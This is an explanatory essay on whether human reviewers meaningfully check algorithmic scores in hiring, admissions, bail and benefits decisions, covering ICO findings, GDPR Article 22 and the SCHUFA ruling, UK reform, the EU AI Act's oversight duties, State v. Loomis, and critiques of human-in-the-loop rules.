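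Albright found in earlier work that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommended default with harsher terms when the defendant was black than when a comparable defendant was white. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare call workers narrowed a racial gap in the software's recommendations. Neither study shows that overrides generally make decisions fairer or less fair.

### Green candidates and red candidates

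Recruiters often receive far more applications than they can read. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, reported on employers that use software to score job applicants. A typical tool analyses written answers and skills tests, then gives each candidate a "fit" score based on weights the recruiter has chosen. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concludes in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the findings, that in practice the tools were making some of the decisions by themselves.

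In a case study in the chapter, a manager can see each candidate's answers and their red, amber or green rating. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and the software marks 40 green, 60 amber and 200 red. Reading an application properly takes six minutes, so reading them all would take 30 hours. The manager reads the 40 green applications and 20 of the amber ones, which takes six hours. She then spends five seconds on each red one, or about 17 minutes in total.

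The manager makes her own decisions about the green candidates. If 16 of the 40 are suitable, she can reject the other 24 and correct the software's mistakes. But she does not take a second look at the red candidates, so if ten of them are also suitable, none has a realistic chance of getting through. For that group, she is passing on the software's decision. Her review can therefore correct only one kind of mistake, which is marking an unsuitable person green.

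The manager may be serving her employer quite well. She finds a suitable green candidate for every 15 minutes of reading, but would need two hours to find each suitable red one. An employer with one vacancy has little reason to spend that extra time. The rejected candidates lose out, and they may meet similar software at the next employer.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied. This is good evidence of a gap between the official process and the real one, but it doesn't show how many suitable candidates employers missed. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

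In another ICO example, a recruiter reads every candidate's answers, considers the software's ranking alongside other information such as CVs, and decides about each person. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. Checking a random sample of red candidates would be much cheaper and would show the employer how many good people it was losing, but it would not give red candidates outside the sample a human decision.

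### Two scores for the same applicant

A score could still sway a reviewer who reads everything. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional, and its admissions officers had to handle more applications with less information.

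Lee and colleagues built two models that estimated each applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate. Officers saw the result as a score from 1 to 10, with each score covering a tenth of the range.

The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For example, one model might give somebody a 7 and the other a 5. For each applicant, Lee and colleagues chose at random which score the officers would see, and didn't tell them which model had produced it. If the scores swayed officers, they should have admitted more of the applicants whose higher score appeared on the screen:

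| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Before rounding, the overall difference was 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21), which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But when only 4% of applicants get in, one extra percentage point would raise a person's chances by a quarter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to an applicant.

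The average also includes many small differences, since 45% of these applicants had scores only one step apart. Lee and colleagues checked whether the effect was larger where the models disagreed more, and found an inconsistent pattern. However, their breakdown contains a mistake, because for applicants whom model 1 scored higher, the effects listed for each size of gap have the opposite sign to the differences in the admission rates beside them.

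With those signs corrected, applicants whose two scores were two to six steps apart were admitted about 4.2% of the time when officers saw the higher score and 3.1% when they saw the lower one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but this comparison was not planned. The increase also appeared only at gaps of two or three steps, although larger gaps should have had more effect if officers were following the score. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but it is weak evidence that the score influenced officers' decisions.

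The experiment measures how much the scores influenced officers' decisions, not whether those decisions were right. Nobody knows which applicants the university should have admitted, because it was choosing a class with several aims in mind, and neither of an applicant's two scores was the wrong one. An officer who ignored an excellent scoring system would show no influence from it, but might make worse decisions than an officer who followed it closely.

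A finding of no influence also has more than one possible explanation. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them while understanding that a 7 and a 5 aren't very different. Both models were trained on the same university's past decisions, so they may have shared a bias. If both gave low scores to the same kind of applicant, officers could have followed that bias without the experiment detecting it. Every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show what officers would have done without one.

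The officers probably resisted partly because of how the university used the score. It told experienced staff to treat the number as a rough guide to where to focus, and it never rejected or advanced anyone on the score alone. The officers could also read essays and recommendation letters. People in the résumé experiment, who did follow biased advice, were choosing between equally qualified candidates, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most.

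### What the organisation makes easy

A heavy caseload and little time make a reviewer more likely to follow a score when that is the quickest option. If a candidate is scored red, a hiring manager can reject them with one click, but she has to read the application before she can defend inviting them to an interview.

Reviewers who are short of time don't always defer to the score. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and typically included no questions for the defendant. The judges still overrode the software in 18% of cases. A hurried judge can react to one striking fact, such as a serious charge, as easily as to a score. More time might have improved the judges' overrides without changing their number.

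Requiring approval can also discourage overrides. In the same city, court staff could recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Judges didn't need permission, and nearly half of their overrides were lenient. An employee might understandably be reluctant to ask a supervisor to approve the release of someone who might commit a crime. But the two jobs differed in other ways, so the approval rule may explain only part of the gap in leniency.

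Fear of blame may explain why Kentucky's judges followed lenient recommendations that told them nothing new about the risk. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less costly to judges by reducing their liability. The earlier cost formula shows how this could work. Suppose a judge counts a needless detention as a loss of 3 and a release that goes wrong as a loss of 2. She should detain a defendant only if the chance of trouble is above 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. If she also expects blame when a release goes wrong, her threshold falls:

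| Situation | Blame for a release that goes wrong | She detains above |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores blame | 0 | 60% |
| No recommendation | 3 | 37.5% |
| The software recommends release | 1 | 50% |
| The software recommends detention | 6 | 27% |

The judge would detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 45% if she had no recommendation, but release him if the software recommended it. The recommendation doesn't change her estimate. Understanding the software better wouldn't change her decision, because she is responding to what will happen to her if the release goes wrong.

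Elections provide some evidence that concern for reputation makes judges defer more to algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

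Reviewers also learn about only some of their mistakes. A judge may hear when someone she released commits a violent crime, but she can't learn that someone she jailed would have caused no trouble. An employer sees how its new employee performs, but not how the candidates rated red would have done. This one-sided feedback can make reviewers too cautious. The less successful bail judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. That case provided almost no information about the next defendant, and the change didn't detectably improve the judges' results.

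An employer could fill this gap by interviewing a few randomly chosen red candidates without telling the interviewers which colour the candidates were given. A court can't release people at random, but it could give its judges the kind of pooled figures suggested for the benefits office, along with estimates like those of Angelova and colleagues.

### Reading an override rate

Organisations often point to overrides as evidence that their staff think for themselves, and critics point to a shortage of overrides as evidence of rubber-stamping. The rate alone doesn't support either conclusion. Suppose the software gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases, and three reviewers handle the same cases:

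| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice rejected | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Overrides at random | 8 | about 1 | about 7 | about 16 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but the random one makes more errors than the person who approves everything. The successful and unsuccessful bail judges also overrode the software at similar rates. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode a tool more often ended up with worse employees.

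If the software gave wrong advice in only one case out of 100, a perfect reviewer would override it 1% of the time, almost the same rate as somebody who never opened a file. Reviewers can also agree with the software without relying on it. Lee and colleagues note that judges in the randomised trial followed most of the recommendations they saw, yet seeing them had little overall effect on their decisions.

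A low override rate is more informative when someone knows how often the software is wrong. In the benefits office, 70 of every 100 red claims are honest. If the office treats red as advice to stop payment, and a caseworker overrides it for only two of every 100 red claims, at least 68 honest people lose their money. That would be strong evidence that something is wrong, but the cause could be an unreasonable threshold, files that contain no evidence of honesty, or a caseworker who doesn't read them. Logs of which files she opened, and a second reading by a colleague who can't see the colour, would help to identify the cause.

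The office should also calculate the override rate separately for each category, because the combined rate can make review look more active than it is. The hiring manager overrode the software in 10% of all cases by rejecting 24 of the 40 green candidates, but she gave none of the 200 red candidates an interview.

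## When the law treats a scored case as a human decision

A hiring manager who clicks 200 times to reject 200 candidates the software marked red has formally made 200 decisions. If a regulator concludes that the software really made them, as the ICO has concluded about this kind of review, the candidates gain rights they would not otherwise have.

In the EU, those rights come mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side,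 contest the result and have a human intervene. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These special duties apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, although the GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy apply either way. An organisation that wants to avoid the special duties therefore has a good reason to put a person at the end of the process and call the software "decision support".

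### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these estimates to lenders as scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

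The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

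In the judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court divided Article 22 into three requirements:

1. There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. Once the score itself was the decision, this was easy to show, because software produced it.
3. The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

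The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court therefore did not need to examine what the bank employee did, because it had placed the decision at an earlier step, before she was involved. The result would have been the same even if she had read the whole application and fully understood the score.

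The judgment left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Article 22 prohibits scoring of this kind unless an exception applies, so the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether a German statute authorised it. The court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court did not give a figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, but "almost all cases" is a rough standard. The ratings used by the hiring manager's employer would easily meet it, since none of her red candidates got through. The visa and bail tools would not, since the visa officers at Croydon granted 49% of red visit applications and the American bail judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain.

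A refusal rate is still an imperfect measure of influence. Suppose a bank would refuse 10 out of 100 low-scoring applicants if it never saw the scores, and refuses 50 when it does. The score accounts for 40 of the 50 refusals, even though half of the applicants get their loans. Another bank might refuse 95 out of 100 after reading the applications carefully, and would have refused 95 without the scores too. Its refusal rate is higher, but the score added no refusals. To measure the score's influence, a court would need to know what the bank would have done without it, which the court will rarely know.

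It is also unclear how far the judgment extends beyond credit agencies. The Court emphasised that three parties were involved and that, without its ruling, the person could not get an explanation from either company. The benefits office runs its software itself, or at least can ask its supplier how it works, so a claimant would not face quite the same gap. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data-protection commissioner took a broader view, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for somebody else's decision. This view would cover a great deal of decision support, but a commissioner's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

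In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

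The explanation can show the customer which facts counted against them and help them find any that are wrong. It doesn't have to include the score's record of errors, the part of the first condition that a reviewer most needs.

Courts can also look directly at what the reviewer did. After drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023 treated the deactivations as automated because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud. Uber has appealed. The fine, nearly 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover, gives other companies a strong incentive to add human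 review, but it doesn't guarantee that the review will be any good.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Someone refused a loan could then no longer argue that the lender didn't "need" to refuse them automatically, since its staff could have read the application.

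European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in its position on the package that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). In another paper, it called Article 22 one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

The change may not survive. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 from its first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White describes the position's main changes to the GDPR in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and Article 22 is not among them. The European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, so negotiations on a final text had not begun. Article 22 still applied in the form that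 the CJEU had interpreted.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

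Erskine-Fox describes the reform in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now make significant automated decisions for most purposes if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

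This gives employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. Chambers, a legal publisher, says employers can either accept that their recruitment process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that a person takes a meaningful part. The hiring manager's employer could stop claiming that she reviews the candidates rated red and tell them how to challenge the rating, which would probably help them more than her five-second glance.

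Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the person involved should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
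- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The fourth item is close to the first condition. The last item is less close to the second condition, because it concerns the data used in the decision and not the facts missing from that data. A caseworker could check every figure behind a red label and never ask why the claimant's income had doubled. The list isn't exhaustive, and she would have discretion to act on the redundancy letter if she saw it, but looking for such a letter isn't on the list.

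The ICO expects people to apply these criteria to every decision. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because unchecked cases have no human involvement. This is reasonable for a right that belongs to each person, but it could easily lead an office to do less useful work. At ten minutes a claim, an office could read a random sample of 100 in about 17 hours and get a fair estimate of how often the software goes wrong. If it instead spent those hours giving each of its 1,000 claims one minute, it would have a person's name on each file but learn very little. It would be more honest to accept that the decisions are automated, offer the safeguards and spend the time on the sample.

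Whether these rules apply to a red label also depends on what the office does with it. The rules cover only "significant" decisions. Under the draft, approving or refusing a benefit is significant, but asking for a bank statement probably isn't. The office couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that the software only applies a threshold staff had chosen. The ICO excludes systems that only carry out a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, but includes those that evaluate someone's personal information, as a fraud score does.

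Regulators had been moving in this direction for years. Data Protection Report (2019) summarised an early ICO view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. But the ICO's (2026) assessment of the new guidance's likely impact cites evidence that implementation is still inconsistent.

The new guidance had not settled the matter by spring 2026. It was still a draft, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and consultation closed on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned a final version for the summer, followed by a statutory code that isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account, but it was still forthcoming in November, according to Legal 500's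 *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

### Taking part and doing better

A person can meet the British test and still make decisions worse. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were clearly involved in the ICO's sense, but most of them did worse than the software when they overrode it.

The caseworker found more fraud by investigating every red claim, without knowing how the software worked. If she had stopped payments on the same basis, the ICO would probably have called those decisions automated, even if the list was good.

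The legal test is therefore whether a person had real control, which matters for reasons other than accuracy. It doesn't imply that advice must be understood to be useful. An organisation can pass the test without showing that its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

By contrast, the main duties in the EU's AI Act don't depend on whether a decision is solely automated. Annex III lists many of the uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Software that does only minor or preparatory work is exempt, unless it profiles people.

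Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on it (automation bias). Another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

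Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness alone won't do much to correct it. In Skitka's experiment, warning people about overreliance reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The reviewers who read knee scans and the judges who set bail had the opposite problem and rejected too much correct advice. Article 14 doesn't mention that tendency, and a reviewer who has heard only about automation bias may become too ready to override.

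The article's most concrete rule concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them would accept 20% of wrong matches. Both will accept only 4% if they judge independently, but the figure stays at 20% if the second person simply trusts the first. Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than people working alone, so the word "separately" is essential. The rule also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each person would reject 10% of them, two independent checks will reject 19%.

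These duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but did not take effect then. The EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which advises businesses to prepare their records and oversight before then.

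### Five warnings in Wisconsin

In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had already tried to make reviewers aware of a score's limits in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison.

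Loomis argued that using a COMPAS score to sentence him violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighed the facts, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that statistics about groups could not support an individual sentence. The court rejected his appeal, partly because the trial judge had said he would have given the same sentence without the score.

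The court did limit how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also carry written warnings:

1. The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors.
2. The score rests on data about groups, so it identifies high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
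3. Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
4. The company compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated the score on Wisconsin's population.
5. The company designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

This is a direct attempt to meet the first condition, and the last two warnings are useful. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong for her state and was built for another purpose, but not whether it is too high or too low.

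The third warning is harder to use. A score can rate more members of one group as high-risk and still be correct, as with groups A and B earlier. The judge should discount it only if it overestimates their risk, and judges can't tell from the warning whether COMPAS does. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly argued that the warnings don't convey how strong the objections are, and that judges under pressure to use the scores have no means of evaluating them.

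The second warning could even mislead. If 60% of people with a given score reoffend, a judge's best estimate of the chance that a defendant with that score will reoffend is 60%, until she learns something else about him. All predictions of this kind are based on groups, including the ones she makes from experience.

The warnings would be more useful if they included numbers. A judge could use a statement such as "of 500 Wisconsin defendants with this score, 200 were arrested again within two years", followed by the same figures for each racial group. No one could have written that statement in 2016, because nobody had validated the scores on Wisconsin defendants.

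The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to meet. Almost every defendant with a high score has a record that would support a harsh sentence. If the score makes a judge more cautious, she can cite that record without knowing, or admitting, that the score changed her mind.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that most rules of this kind wrongly assume that reviewers can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. The 41 policies he reviewed take three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that a human keep discretion, and the rest require oversight to be "meaningful". All three depend on that assumption, which he finds the evidence generally contradicts.

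He thinks the rules can also do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial tool can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, much as the Home Office did when it defended visa streaming. If the tool then causes an injustice, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

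Green would require an agency, before it adopts the tool, to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could refuse permission.

The benefits office could run much of the test on old claims whose outcomes it knows. Suppose caseworkers review 100 old red claims, of which 70 are honest, and clear only 5 of the honest ones. The office could no longer tell claimants that human review protects them from wrongly losing their money. It might then give caseworkers the payslips, raise the threshold or use the list only to arrange phone calls, before repeating the test.

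Green is somewhat more pessimistic about reviewers than the evidence warrants. The Allegheny hotline workers noticed many scores that were too low, although they had unusually good access to other information. A test like the one he proposes would show which offices have such advantages, so his proposal doesn't depend on reviewers failing everywhere.

A test before adoption can't show how people will behave years later. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old practices, so agencies would have to repeat the test regularly. Also, if a tool fails the test, the agency goes back to unaided judgement, which nobody has tested and may be worse. In the benefits office, the caseworker alone found far fewer frauds than the flawed list did. A fair version of Green's rule would hold unaided judgement to the same standard as the tool.

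### Other reasons for having a person

Defenders of human review can reply that correcting errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price write that a human reviewer may also be there to justify a decision, to take responsibility for it, or to protect the dignity of the person it affects. Lawmakers often fail to say which purpose they have in mind, and a reviewer who suits one may be useless for another.

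Of the purposes of human review, dignity is the one Green's evidence undermines least. A claimant who loses her rent money may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who understands what an eviction means, even if the software is more accurate than that person. But this requires someone who listens and can change the result. The hiring manager who spends five seconds on a red application does nothing for the candidate's dignity, and the candidate doesn't know the review took place.

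Accountability has similar requirements. It makes sense to hold a caseworker responsible if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If she had two minutes and needed a manager's permission to disagree, the manager and the people who set her workload should answer for the result.

The case for contestability is stronger still, because a challenge gives the reviewer new information. She may have known no more than the software when she first saw the red label, but a claimant who appeals can supply the redundancy letter. Article 22 and the UK's new rules both provide for this kind of review after a decision, and Green's objections to routine checking are much weaker against it.

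Appeals don't justify keeping a bad threshold, however, because they help only the people who make them. Suppose the office stops all 100 red payments, half of the 70 honest claimants appeal, and the reviewer restores payment to 32 of those 35. The other 38 honest claimants still lose their money, and the 32 who win may have missed a month's rent by then. People who are ill, speak little English or have never heard of the right to appeal are likely to be among the 38.

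The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, addressed these problems in a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decision-making. The EDPS considers many common assumptions about oversight too optimistic, including the idea that adding a person is enough to prevent a system's errors. To be effective, a reviewer must understand what the system is doing, be able to intervene in time, and feel free to overrule it. The organisations that build and use the system must create those conditions, and they remain responsible for the results.

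The bail judges had nearly everything on the EDPS's list except time, which shows that its requirements are only a starting point. An office that met them all would still need Green's test to find out whether its reviewers improve anything.
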